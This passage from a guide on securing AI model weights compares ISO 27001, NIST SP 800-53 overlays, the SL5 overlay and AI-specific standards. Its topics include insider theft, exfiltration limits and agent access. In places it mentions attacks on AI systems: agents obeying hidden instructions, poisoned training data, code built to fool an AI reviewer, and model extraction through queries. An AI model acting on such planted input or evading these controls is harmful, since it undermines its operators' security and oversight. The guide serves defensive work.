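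### What the standard leaves open

ISO 27001 doesn't specify which attacker a control has to stop. A second company could also have ten administrators but give them all permanent rights that a manager reviews once a year. It would still be restricting and managing privileged rights, so it could plausibly meet control 8.2 if its risk owner accepted the remaining risk. Yet those rights would be exposed for more than 30 times as many hours as the example company's. RAND's levels, by contrast, are defined by the attacker they are meant to stop.

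The organization also chooses the scope of its certification. Copla, which sells compliance services, describes assessing an AI analytics supplier whose valid ISO 27001 certificate covered its core infrastructure but not the AI system Copla planned to use. The standard requires a company to consider how activities inside the scope depend on other organizations, but this is a weak safeguard when the excluded part, such as a training cluster, belongs to the company itself.

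The controls also have no specific rules for weights or agents. Access rules in ISO 27002 can apply to a person, a device or a service, so an AI agent can be treated as another identity. But the guidance doesn't cover an agent that works for a particular researcher and should have only the rights that both of them hold, or an agent that follows instructions hidden in a document. Its advice on data leakage focuses mainly on channels such as email, file transfers and portable drives, not on a model's answers.

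Defenders of the standard reply that its users are supposed to fill in these details. ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), guidance on using ISO standards within a wider security framework, argues that a risk-based approach responds to the risks an organization faces, takes account of its limited resources and adapts as technology changes. It adds that people who need more detailed rules for a specific purpose can obtain them separately. A fixed list of AI controls written in 2022 would now be out of date, since few companies then had agents running experiments overnight.

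This is a good defense of the standard as a management tool. The example company can write "withstands an OC3 attacker" into its risk criteria, put the whole cluster in scope and add controls such as C1. ISO 27001 then gives it a system for meeting those commitments. Legal duties become part of that system too, because the standard requires a company to identify the relevant requirements of regulators and customers. The example company has signed the European code of practice, so it has to plan for insider threats regardless of its own risk appetite.

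The reply is less convincing when most of the harm would fall on other people. The risk owner is accountable to the company, and may sincerely judge that a theft would cost it less than the controls. The standard doesn't require the risk owner to count the damage a stolen model could do elsewhere, unless a law or contract does. Customers who care about this should ask for the scope, the risk criteria and the Statement of Applicability as well as the certificate.

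### Adding AI controls to an existing system

Researchers and agencies have tried to supply the missing detail without replacing ISO 27001. The *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, published in 2023 by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has three layers. The first is ordinary security for the computers and networks that AI runs on, the second adds practices specific to AI, and the third adds practices for a particular sector, such as health or energy. A company with an ISO 27001 management system therefore already has much of the first layer and can build on it.

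*Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) used this framework to look for gaps in IT-Grundschutz, a security catalogue from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) that is compatible with ISO 27001 but far more detailed. The method resembles the mapping procedure above. Pötsch identified common uses of AI, described the infrastructure behind them, and tried to cover each part with an existing module of the catalogue. Any part that no existing module covered needed a new one, with its own risk analysis.

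Much of the infrastructure already had a match, including modules for Kubernetes, cloud services, outsourcing and backups. Pötsch proposed four additions:

- AI cyber governance, covering responsibilities, legal compliance and monitoring.
- Data, covering the protection, origin and use of training data.
- AI model, covering security, manipulation and environmental impact.
- AI platform, covering the secure setup and operation of AI services.

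Pötsch would keep these security modules inside the information security management system. A separate AI management system, based on ISO 42001, would handle matters such as transparency and data quality. This division makes sense for the example company too, because it keeps two teams from writing separate access rules for the same cluster.

The proposal is less helpful on the rules themselves. Pötsch describes each module in a paragraph, without individual requirements that an auditor could check, and doesn't report testing the modules at a company. The descriptions also don't specifically mention the theft of weights, which would presumably come under security in the model module. The work supports extending an existing system but doesn't show that the four modules would stop an attack.

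Pötsch's legal argument concerns Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. Pötsch cites European Commission researchers who regard ISO 27001 as a foundation for meeting that article but find that current standards do not cover AI-specific threats well enough. Newer documents such as ISO 27090 are meant to help fill this gap. The example company's duty comes from Article 55, so the argument applies to it only by analogy.

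### Faults in published mappings

Compliance software vendors and consultancies publish many ready-made mappings between ISO 27001 and AI. These can save time, but a buyer should check them for a few common faults first.

The easiest problem to spot is the use of old control numbers. Copla's table of AI readings uses the 2013 numbers, such as A.8.1.1 for the asset inventory, which is now 5.9. It also mislabels A.9.2.3 as "User Access Provisioning", which was A.9.2.2 in the 2013 edition. A.9.2.3 was the management of privileged access rights, and ISMS.online, another compliance company, correctly lists 8.2 as its successor. A reader who relied on Copla's label could end up at 5.18, which covers access rights in general, and miss 8.2, the control that matters most for administrators.

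Current control numbers have two parts and begin with 5, 6, 7 or 8, so a control number with three parts comes from the old edition. Some controls have merged, such as the three old ones now combined in 5.18, so replacing old numbers one by one won't fully correct a table that uses them. The correspondence table at the back of ISO 27002 shows where each old control went. ISO's own guidance on security frameworks, first published in 2018, didn't switch to the 2022 controls until February 2026.

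Copla recommends listing training data, model weights and the points where users reach a model as separate assets, each with an owner. This is a sound way to apply the inventory control, and a company could act on it, though Copla's numbering of the controls is weaker than its advice.

Matching by title alone is harder to notice, because the result looks complete. Advisera's *How to handle artificial intelligence threats using ISO 27001* uses the current control numbers, but many of its entries repeat the control's title with "AI" added. For access control, it recommends ensuring that only authorized people can access and modify machine learning systems and data, and for change management, a change management process for AI systems. It also omits control 8.2. If an entry would suit a payroll system equally well with "AI" deleted, the company still has to do the mapping.

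Vendors also attach numbers to their mappings. The Art of Service says that control 8.2 maps to 133 other controls, and ISMS.online promises customers an "81% Headstart". A buyer can't use either figure without knowing what counts as a match or as finished work. For example, a vendor could advertise 100 percent coverage of the 19 controls in the tables above because they all have a meaning for AI infrastructure, but a stricter count would give zero because each one also has an entry in the gap column.

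## Using NIST SP 800-53 and its AI overlays

ISO 27001's control on privileged access is one sentence long, so the example company had to write its own rules on second approvals and time limits. SP 800-53 covers the same topics in far more detail. US federal agencies generally choose their safeguards from it, and private companies can use it too.

### How the catalogue works

SP 800-53 sorts its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control and SC for system and communications protection. Many controls have enhancements, numbered in parentheses, that add stricter or more specific requirements. For example, AC-3 requires a system to enforce its access rules, and AC-3(2) adds dual authorization. Each entry has a short binding text and a longer discussion that explains it.

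The binding text often contains blanks for the organization to fill in. The example company could complete four of them from decisions it has already made:

| Control | What the organization must specify | Example company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) Dual authorization | Actions that need two people | Opening a shell on a live model server, releasing a model, changing key rules |
| CM-7(5) Authorized software | Programs covered, and how often to review the approved list | All programs in both weight enclaves; every three months |
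| PS-3 Personnel screening | When to repeat background checks | Every year for the 34 people in sensitive roles |
| SC-7(10) Prevent exfiltration | How often to test | Every three months, and after any change to an enclave's network |

An assessor can check these entries against what the company does, but the catalogue allows weak values. A company could complete the entry for exfiltration tests by specifying one every ten years.

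A company using ISO 27001 begins with its own risk assessment, while one using NIST's method first classifies each system by the harm a breach could do. Moderate impact means serious harm, and high impact means severe or catastrophic harm. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* provides a starting set of controls for low, moderate and high impact, plus a privacy baseline for systems at any level. The company then adjusts the set to its circumstances. Starting from a baseline makes it harder to overlook an ordinary safeguard, but neither the baselines nor ISO 27001 specifies which attacker a system should withstand.

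An outside auditor can certify the company's management system at the end of the ISO process. In NIST's process, assessors test the controls on a particular system, and a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A private company that follows SP 800-53 on its own gets no general certificate to show customers.

### NIST's overlay project

NIST is writing overlays that adapt the catalogue to AI. They cover five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST plans to publish them in five reports:

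| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and method |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| NISTIR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| NISTIR 8605D | Using single and multiple agents |

The example company most needs 8605C, where NIST proposes to link SP 800-53 to two of its other documents. SP 800-218A covers secure software development for generative AI and identifies the model files that most need protection. The draft AI 800-1 covers the misuse of powerful models.

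The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that a September executive order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST didn't change its older documents, so anyone searching for the overlays should try both names. In SP 800-53, SI already stands for system and information integrity, so SI-4 is a system monitoring control for any computer system.

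### Moderate or high impact

NIST builds an overlay by matching the attacks in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning to controls that could counter them, then tailoring those controls to the use case. It assumes that the organization has classified its AI system as moderate impact and has already implemented the moderate baseline. NIST has asked for comments on the moderate-impact assumption and intends to revisit it.

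*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, recommends starting from the high baseline instead. It covers single-owner data centers that train the most advanced models. It argues that SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and similar standards work well in the settings they were written for, but that some of their assumptions don't hold for a training cluster.

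SP 800-53 relies partly on defenders being able to inspect traffic as it crosses a boundary, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between processors over very fast internal links that have no inspection points. The management network, which administrators use to restart machines and update firmware, is another weakness because an attacker who controls it can spread across the whole cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends documenting where the internal links and management network need substitute safeguards, and preparing separate response plans for stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and sabotaged training data.

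The two starting points differ partly because they are for different kinds of systems. NIST's examples for predictive AI are software that forecasts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants, and a moderate impact rating could be reasonable for many such systems. The theft of a model that could help someone build a weapon fits the definition of high impact much better.

None of the three baselines, not even the high one, includes AC-3(2) or SC-7(10), two of the example company's main safeguards. A company that wants them has to add them itself.

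### What the January outline asks for

In its January 2026 outline on predictive AI, NIST gives sample entries for 11 controls and lists nearly 50 more as candidates. Six of the 11 go beyond the moderate baseline. The entries mostly add discussion. None changes a control's binding text, and only one suggests a value for a parameter that the control leaves organizations to set. It suggests that they scan for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes, and at intervals they choose.

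In its access matrix, the example company followed NIST's advice on separate machine identities, which comes from the discussion of AC-6, least privilege. NIST links the control to poisoning attacks, in which someone corrupts a model or its training data, so write access matters as well as read access. But the discussion doesn't limit how many people may read the weights or how long an access right may last, so the owner of the "before" matrix could claim to have considered it while changing very little.

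The entry for SC-7(10) fits an AI developer poorly. NIST applies the control to deployment and maintenance but not to training, reasoning that exfiltration may have less impact during training and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it. At the example company, a theft from the training enclave could be worse than one from a public server.

NIST is mainly concerned here with what an attacker can learn by using the application. An attacker might query a model until it reveals parts of its training data, or plant data that makes such queries work better. NIST suggests testing for this at a frequency that depends on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

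This emphasis makes sense for predictive AI, because the models are often small. A 50-megabyte model would take about 21 minutes to transfer at the example company's limit of 40 kilobytes a second, so a bandwidth limit would hardly protect it. The developer overlay covers much larger files, so it will need a different entry for SC-7(10), which NIST has not yet published.

### A timetable that has slipped

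NIST first aimed to release a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it promised drafts of NISTIR 8605 and 8605A by the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended on June 30.

At the end of May, the publication list for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* contained only the March 2025 taxonomy of attacks. In early December, more than five months after the second deadline, the January outline was still the latest overlay document on the project's page.

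NIST plans to release the remaining drafts through 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The developer overlay comes after the two reports that are already late, and its use will be voluntary, so the example company should write its own entries now and compare them with NIST's when those appear.

### An overlay for the strongest attackers

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is also an overlay on SP 800-53, but the SL5 Task Force, a private group, wrote it for the top of RAND's scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts the group at about 50 participants, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, put the technical track alone at 100 people. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The standard is still at version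 0.1, published in March 2026 and updated on June 4.

The Task Force gives three reasons for building on SP 800-53. High-security organizations already use the catalogue, companies that have implemented it can adopt the additions more easily, and an overlay shows exactly what SL5 adds. The disadvantage is that the overlay makes little sense on its own, and a reader who sees only the additions could easily mistake them for the whole standard.

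Version 0.1 has 43 controls in 10 families. Nearly half concern communications protection or the supply chain, and only four are in the access control family. The Task Force chose measures that take years to prepare:

- The weights stay inside windowless rooms built to the standards that US intelligence agencies use. The walls block sound and radio signals, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.
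- AI chips need their own protected key storage and must be able to keep the host computer out of their memory. Buyers have to request such features before the manufacturer finalizes the chip's design, then test a sample of the chips on delivery.
- Links between sites pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.
- Companies need time to recruit and vet the few people who may enter those rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times.

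The Task Force relies on existing high-security baselines for most other safeguards. It plans to build on Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle information classified as secret. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished companion tool, IL6 combines four sets of requirements: FedRAMP High, for cloud services used by federal agencies; CNSSI 1253, for national security systems; an overlay for classified information; and FedRAMP+, the Defense Department's own additions. If two sets conflict, the later one in this list takes precedence.

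The Task Force has not yet published its detailed mapping from IL6 to SL5. A company that implemented all 43 controls would therefore have only part of an SL5 system and have to work out much of the rest itself. The companion tool lets users add assumptions such as "AI as Insider Threat" and "Distrust Construction Firms", but two other options are still labeled as placeholders.

Several open questions affect what a company would have to build. The Task Force doesn't know whether suitable chips will be available in time. It hasn't decided whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or set the outbound data limits, which depend on a model's size and the expected attacker. It is also unsure how to vet non-US citizens to an equivalent standard and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois permit the monitoring it wants.

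Certification of the secure rooms is also unsettled. Under the current text, the company's own security chief or site security manager certifies them, but the Task Force asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. There is good reason to doubt it, because the certifier works for the company that needs the rooms to open on time.

### The same controls in two overlays

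The table compares NIST's January outline with the SL5 overlay on four controls.

| Control | General requirement | NIST's outline for predictive AI | SL5 overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2) Dual authorization | Require two people for the actions the organization lists | No entry | Focus on operations involving weights and their keys; one of the two people must be a top-level custodian for weight operations |
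| AC-4 Information flow | Enforce the organization's rules on where information may go | No entry | Hold all outside data in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening |
| AC-6 Least privilege | Give people and programs only the access their tasks need | Apply this to users, services, agents, models and pipelines | No entry |
| SC-7(10) Prevent exfiltration | Prevent it, and test at chosen intervals | Stop attackers from extracting information through the deployed application | Use hardware to cap the data leaving each weight enclave |

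A missing entry doesn't always mean a company can skip the control. AC-4 is in the moderate baseline, so NIST assumes the organization already has it. The SL5 overlay likewise relies on the baselines underneath it for least privilege. However, no baseline includes AC-3(2), which requires a second approver. NIST lists the parent control, AC-3, as a candidate for the final overlay, but AC-3 alone would not require a second approver. A company could therefore follow the January outline completely and still let one administrator copy the model without anyone else's approval.

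The SL5 entry for AC-4 covers incoming data, which might contain poisoned training examples, attempts to manipulate a model, or code written to fool an AI reviewer. Automated detectors screen everything a model might read, and people review what the detectors flag. The entry acknowledges that the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

Human review can also grow quickly. Suppose a company screens 27 trillion tokens, the size of Poolside's pool, in documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the detectors flag one document in a million, people have 27,000 to read. At a minute each, that takes 450 hours, or about 11 weeks of full-time work for one person. The SL5 overlay allows reviewers to check a sample instead, as long as it is large enough to show whether the detectors work.

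The two entries for SC-7(10) lead to different equipment and different tests. A company following NIST's outline might hire testers to query its model and see whether it outputs private training data. One following the SL5 overlay would install a hardware limiter and might check that a large dummy file can't get through. Both could truthfully report that they have implemented SC-7(10), although neither test would reveal the weakness the other is designed to find.

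A customer comparing suppliers should therefore ask which overlay each one used and how it filled in the blanks. The example company needs both readings because its public model server is exposed to extraction through queries, and its training enclave holds files an intruder would want to copy whole. For the second reading, the company can use the outbound limit it added to its ISO documents as control C1 as its entry.

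### Starting from the attacks

Kressel, Perrella and colleagues work at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government and maintains ATLAS, a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems. NIST had not issued any AI overlay when they wrote *SAFE-AI* (2025), so they linked ATLAS techniques to SP 800-53 controls themselves.

The AI overlays divide a system into four elements: its environment (such as networks and storage), the software platform, the model and the data. For each threat, they identify controls for the affected elements and describe the risk that would remain. The same control can need different checks for different elements. For example, checking least privilege might mean testing who can alter a training set for the data, and who can start a job for the platform.

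*SAFE-AI* changes three of the seven steps in NIST's risk management process: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. To prepare, organizations should bring in AI specialists and reconsider how much AI-related risk they will accept. For the assessment, the report supplies interview questions with sample answers, because assessors who know only traditional IT may miss attacks specific to AI.

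Kressel and colleagues also tie a model's classification to whether its weights change after it processes sensitive information. If they do, the example company must assume the model now contains that information, because someone may be able to extract it with the right questions. If the weights stay the same, the model itself cannot leak the information later.

If the company fine-tunes a variant on its customers' prompts, the new weights need at least as much protection as the prompt logs, including on evaluation machines. Companies normally move software from less protected development machines to better protected production ones. Training on production data in a development environment moves sensitive information in the opposite direction, and someone who checks only the movement of data files might not notice.

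The report is more useful to the example company as a source of questions than as a list of requirements. It assumes that most organizations get their models from someone else, and much of it deals with hidden flaws in those models. A developer also has to protect a training cluster and years of its own checkpoints. The report's links between threats and controls are expert judgments, so a company still has to test whether a control stops the attack it is linked to.

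### Which catalogue to choose

ISO 27001 is the better first choice for a company whose customers want a certificate, especially if many of them are outside the United States. SP 800-53 suits a company that sells to US federal agencies, or one that expects to need protection against nation-state attackers, since the SL5 overlay builds on it. SP 800-53 also helps engineers who want more precise instructions than ISO 27001 gives.

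Organizations that use both SP 800-53 and ISO 27001 can reuse some of the work. NIST publishes a mapping between SP 800-53 and the 2022 edition of ISO 27001, but describes it as only a "general indication" of coverage. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 — SP 800-53 Coverage*, a community analysis, estimates that SP 800-53 covers an average of 84.5 percent of each of 117 ISO clauses and controls. *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 vs ISO 27001:2022*, from the compliance vendor The Art of Service, estimates that evidence gathered for SP 800-53 would serve 79 of the 93 ISO controls, whereas ISO evidence would serve only 163 of 300 SP 800-53 controls.

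The difference between the two directions is plausible. Proof that two people approved an action can help show that a company meets a general requirement to restrict privileged access, but a company can meet that requirement without having two people approve each action. The figures don't measure how well the controls work. The Art of Service also reports that its reviewers rejected 342 of the 536 ISO-to-NIST matches they examined, or nearly two-thirds.

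The example company should keep ISO 27001 for its management system, because it sells in Europe and already has a Statement of Applicability. It can take detailed controls from SP 800-53 for the two weight enclaves, the key service and the build pipeline. It can add AC-3(2) and SC-7(10) to that statement with their blanks filled in, as in C1.

With a staff of 200, the company would find it hard to justify adopting a full NIST baseline company-wide unless a contract required it. If a US agency wanted to run the model on its own data, it would classify the system and choose the baseline. The company could then reuse much of its existing evidence, but it would have to budget for the controls it never had to document for ISO 27001.

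## What the AI-specific standards add and what they leave out

ISO 27001 and SP 800-53 are general standards, so customers may also ask the example company whether it follows an AI-specific one. Five are likely to come up. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27090 are international. Two are European: the draft prEN 18282, and EN 304 223 from ETSI, a telecommunications standards body. The fifth is the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

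| Standard | Subject | Status in December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing the development and use of AI | Published in 2023 | Voluntary; auditors can certify a company |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security threats specific to AI | Published on October 14, 2026 | Voluntary guidance |
| prEN 18282 | AI-specific security of high-risk systems | Draft | None yet |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI models and systems | Final | Voluntary |
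| AI Controls Matrix | 243 controls covering AI and the computing behind it | Version 1.0.3 | Voluntary |

### The one that could carry legal weight

A company can get a certificate for ISO 42001, as it can for ISO 27001. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, includes ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for the bodies that issue ISO 42001 certificates. ISO 27090 offers only information and advice, for organizations of any size that develop or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2026).

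prEN 18282 could become more powerful than either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonized standard, authorities presume that a product following it meets the matching legal requirements. They then have to prove otherwise if they disagree.

The draft, prEN 18282, supports Article 15 of the AI Act. The example company's main duty comes from Article 55, so the company would not get this presumption of conformity even if the draft were harmonized. But a customer that builds the company's model into recruitment software would benefit, and might pass some of the requirements on to the company.

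The standard is not finished. National standards bodies and others could comment on a draft during the public enquiry from May 15 to July 14, 2026, but the outcome does not appear to be public. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, still lists the May draft. The catalogue entry for *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, gives January 12, 2027, as the publication date.

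That date may depend on whether the draft skips its formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary rule that lets an AI standard do so if it passes its enquiry. Comments from the enquiry, including any requests this summer for stronger rules on infrastructure, would then wait for the next edition. The schedule that CEN-CENELEC members used for the enquiry still shows a formal vote, so this draft may still go to one.

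Outsiders also have trouble following how these standards are drafted. In November, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the drafting more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The AI Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated this October), so there is still some time.

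### What they say about access to infrastructure

ISO 42001 covers access control the least of the AI-specific standards. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* matches the standard's controls to those in SP 800-53. It links account management only to control A.3.2, which deals with roles and responsibilities for AI, and least privilege to A.3.2 and a control on responsible use. It has no links for authentication, network boundaries or encryption.

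The analysis has flaws, such as including AC-13, a control NIST withdrew years ago. But the pattern fits the purpose of ISO 42001, which is to make a company manage its AI responsibly. A company might satisfy A.3.2 by naming the people responsible for a model while letting all 180 technical staff read the weights. A customer therefore learns very little from an ISO 42001 certificate about who can copy the model.

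ETSI's *prEN 304 223* (2025) is more direct. It was open for public comment from September 25 to November 24, 2025, and ETSI published the final version soon afterward. It builds on a voluntary code that the British government issued in January 2025. Under the code, developers should protect confidential weights proportionately, and train and tune models in dedicated environments with least privilege. Those are the right subjects, but "proportionately" leaves each developer to decide how much protection is enough.

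The AI Controls Matrix has the broadest scope. Its 243 clauses, in 18 groups, include 19 on identity and access, 21 on encryption and keys, and 13 on model security. Separate clauses cover privileged roles, access reviews, the training pipeline and restrictions on AI agents. One concerns customers' approval of privileged access by a provider, which the example company could raise with its cloud provider. The matrix puts ordinary security and AI security in one list, whereas ISO 27090 and prEN 18282 concentrate on threats specific to AI.

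### Where the drafters drew the line

The introduction to prEN 18282 acknowledges that an AI system depends on the security of the computers and networks it runs on. It states that conventional requirements for that infrastructure "remain applicable but are outside the scope of this document".

The draft defines conventional cybersecurity as cybersecurity that is not specific to AI. This definition doesn't help much in classifying the protection of model weights, which are kept in an ordinary storage system. A company could argue that protecting them is an AI problem because they are part of an AI model, or a conventional one because a thief would use a stolen password to reach them.

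prEN 18282 has a narrower scope than an earlier proposal that Britain's standards body, BSI, put out for comment. (This BSI is unrelated to the German agency with the same initials.) The proposal also covered attacks that exploit weaknesses in "the underlying ICT infrastructure".

The draft covers five problems: poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks, and flaws in the model. It has clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each one. A further clause covers threats related to generative AI.

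Of the attacks on the list, confidentiality attacks come closest to weight theft. The draft's definition includes extracting model parameters (the weights), but a note adds that such attacks "exploit observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces". That wording fits someone who questions a model until its answers reveal something secret much better than it fits an administrator who copies the weight file.

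ISO 27090 covers theft more clearly. *ISO/IEC 27090*, a review by the specialist website ISO27001security, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including model stealing, which means taking the model itself as well as its training data. The standard has about a page on each attack, covering what it is, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. That is enough detail for a company to add weight theft to its list of risks, but not enough to design an enclave.

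### Does access fall between the two groups?

A reasonable objection is that no standard sets rules for who may access the machines that hold a model, because the AI standards leave infrastructure to the general ones, and ISO 27001 and SP 800-53 never mention model weights. Two thefts at the example company show how far this is true.

A competitor may try to copy a public model through its answers. prEN 18282 includes measures against this under confidentiality attacks, and has a separate clause on testing for such attacks. ISO 27090 also covers it. The general standards help much less, because the competitor is using an ordinary customer account as intended.

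In the other case, an administrator opens an approved root shell on a model server and copies the weights. prEN 18282 probably treats this as a conventional security problem. ISO 27090 names this kind of theft and relies on established security practices for much of the protection. The general standards' rules on privileged rights cover the administrator's access, but none of these standards requires the company to protect weights with dual authorization, the safeguard most likely to have stopped the theft.

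Neither group covers the details that require knowledge of both security and AI. Someone has to decide how many people may read the weights, how much data may leave an enclave that holds a terabyte, and what happens to the copy on a test machine. General standards can't cover these questions for every industry, and prEN 18282 places most of them outside its scope.

The drafters reply that companies should use the standards together. prEN 18282 recommends in an annex that companies include AI in their information security management system, and ISO 27090 has a clause on applying information security. Dividing the subject among the standards also means that the example company doesn't have to reconcile several sets of rules for the same login.

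This is a good reply for a company that already has ISO 27001 in place, but a weaker one for a company that does not, because the connection to ISO 27001 is optional. prEN 18282 has no normative references, which means it lists no other document that a company must follow to comply with it. Its annex on management systems is only a recommendation. Under the draft, readers should also use it alongside other harmonized standards for the AI Act, but prEN 18282 is the only standard with cybersecurity in its title in the Luxembourg list of the responsible committee's main standards.

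A supplier could therefore carry out every measure in prEN 18282 and still keep its model in a badly protected storage bucket. The law would still require appropriate security for a high-risk system, but a customer could not detect the problem from the supplier's claim to follow the European standard. The customer should also ask which standard the supplier uses for the underlying infrastructure.

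The example company can avoid the gap by keeping one list of risks, with the attacks from ISO 27090 and prEN 18282 added to its ISO 27001 risk assessment. Where a document leaves a matter to "established practice", the company can write down which practice it follows.

### Are insiders missing from ISO 27090?

ISO27001security criticizes the published standard for focusing on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries while "largely disregarding" accidents and insider threats. Its earlier post on the final draft, *AI security standard 27090*, more mildly called these risks "underrepresented".

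The published table of contents partly supports the criticism. The three main clauses cover applying information security, types of compromise, and mitigations. The annexes match attacks to stages of a system's life and to assets, describe AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and cover federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data. Staff, contractors and insiders do not appear in any of these headings or in the main attacks the reviewer lists.

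However, the standard sorts attacks by method, and an employee can use most of the methods. A researcher can poison training data more easily than an outsider can, and an administrator is well placed to steal a model. The pages on those attacks may well apply to both of these insiders. The headings show that insiders have no section of their own, but this doesn't mean the standard disregards them.

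Even the narrower complaint matters, because defending against insiders takes different measures. Detecting strange queries won't catch an employee who never queries the model. RAND's list of attack methods has a category for human intelligence, which prompts a company to consider vetting and separation of duties in a way that a list organized only by technical method doesn't.

An AI standard can cover access control. ISO27001security describes a companion draft on privacy in AI systems that includes insider risk among its threats and limiting access among its remedies.

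prEN 18282 may have a similar blind spot. It defines the cybersecurity of AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties", a phrase that comes from the AI Act. An employee with valid access is not obviously a third party. The example company should therefore note beside each attack whether an employee, a contractor or an AI agent could carry it out. It can then take the remedies from ISO 27001.

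### What 74.4 percent coverage means

Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* estimates that SP 800-53 covers an average of 74.4 percent of each of the 243 clauses in the AI Controls Matrix, about ten points less than the same group's figure for ISO 27001. A company that already uses SP 800-53 might therefore hope to meet most of the matrix without extra work.

For each clause, the analysts picked the relevant SP 800-53 controls and explained how they help and what they leave out. They then gave the clause a percentage for how well the controls meet its intent, even if the wording differs. The analysts call the percentage an informed estimate. They did not use a formula, and they advise having a qualified assessor check the percentage before anyone relies on it in an audit.

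| Coverage | Score | Clauses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85–100% | 37 | 15% |
| Substantial | 65–84% | 161 | 66% |
| Partial | 40–64% | 43 | 18% |
| Weak | 1–39% | 2 | 1% |

Coverage is below 65 percent for almost one clause in five. The average obscures this because it weights every clause equally, so synchronizing clocks counts as much as restricting what AI agents can reach. If coverage of agent access fell from 60 percent to zero, the average would drop by only a quarter of a percentage point.

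The overall average can also hide a low score for a whole group. If all 13 clauses on model security scored 40 percent, the other 230 would need to average only 76.3 percent for the overall figure to stay at 74.4. The analysts' comments suggest that model security is among the weakest groups. The analysts write that SP 800-53 has no equivalent to the matrix's model security controls, no model registry and no controls for adversarial machine learning, but they find that it does have a control that directly addresses clock synchronization.

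Some of the comments also don't match the clauses they accompany. Under "Agent Access Restriction", the analysis discusses separate roles for data scientists and engineers. It covers the identities of AI agents under the previous clause, which is about modifying outputs. The comment on making models robust against attack is about access to weights, and the one on data poisoning is about synthetic data. It looks as if the analysts worked from a different list of controls, perhaps an earlier draft.

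These mismatches are most common in the AI-specific clauses, which are the ones a company would most want to check. Scores for clauses about passwords or backups are probably reasonable estimates, but a score for agent access may describe something else entirely. The example company should itself read the 19 clauses on identity and the 13 on model security, which would take two working days at half an hour per clause.

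### Five needs compared

The table compares the standards on five things the example company needs. "Named" means that at least one standard addresses the need directly, and "general" means that the company has to apply a broader rule to it. The table omits ISO 42001 because it adds little beyond assigning responsibilities. It also omits the SL5 overlay, which is more detailed on custody and outbound limits.

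| Need | ISO 27001 and SP 800-53 | AI-specific standards | How specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight custody | Restrict access to any sensitive file; SP 800-53 offers two-person approval as an option | ISO 27090 covers model stealing; ETSI's standard builds on a code that asks for proportionate protection of weights; the AI Controls Matrix covers model integrity and signing | Theft is named, but most rules on who may hold the weights are general |
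| Agent identity | Treat an agent as another account; NIST's draft outline applies least privilege to agents | The AI Controls Matrix has clauses on agents' access and boundaries | Named, mainly in the matrix |
| Insider threat | Screen staff and divide conflicting duties | The AI Controls Matrix also covers screening and separation of duties; ISO 27090 has no section on insiders; prEN 18282 refers to third parties | Named for staff in general, not for people who handle weights |
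| Exfiltration limits | SP 800-53 has a control on preventing exfiltration and testing for it; ISO 27001 covers data leakage | prEN 18282 covers extraction through a model's outputs; the AI Controls Matrix covers data loss from staff devices | Named in SP 800-53, but with no maximum rate |
| Evaluation copies | Keep an inventory and delete what is no longer needed; ISO 27002 advises protecting temporary copies | The AI Controls Matrix covers separate production and non-production environments | General |

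## Putting the controls in place and checking that they work

Suppose the example company has finished its access matrix and its mappings but has not yet changed any permissions. It can't make every change at once, because many of the planned restrictions depend on software it hasn't built. If it removed the evaluators' access to the weights before the evaluation service worked, testing would stop, and someone would quietly restore that access.

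### The first year

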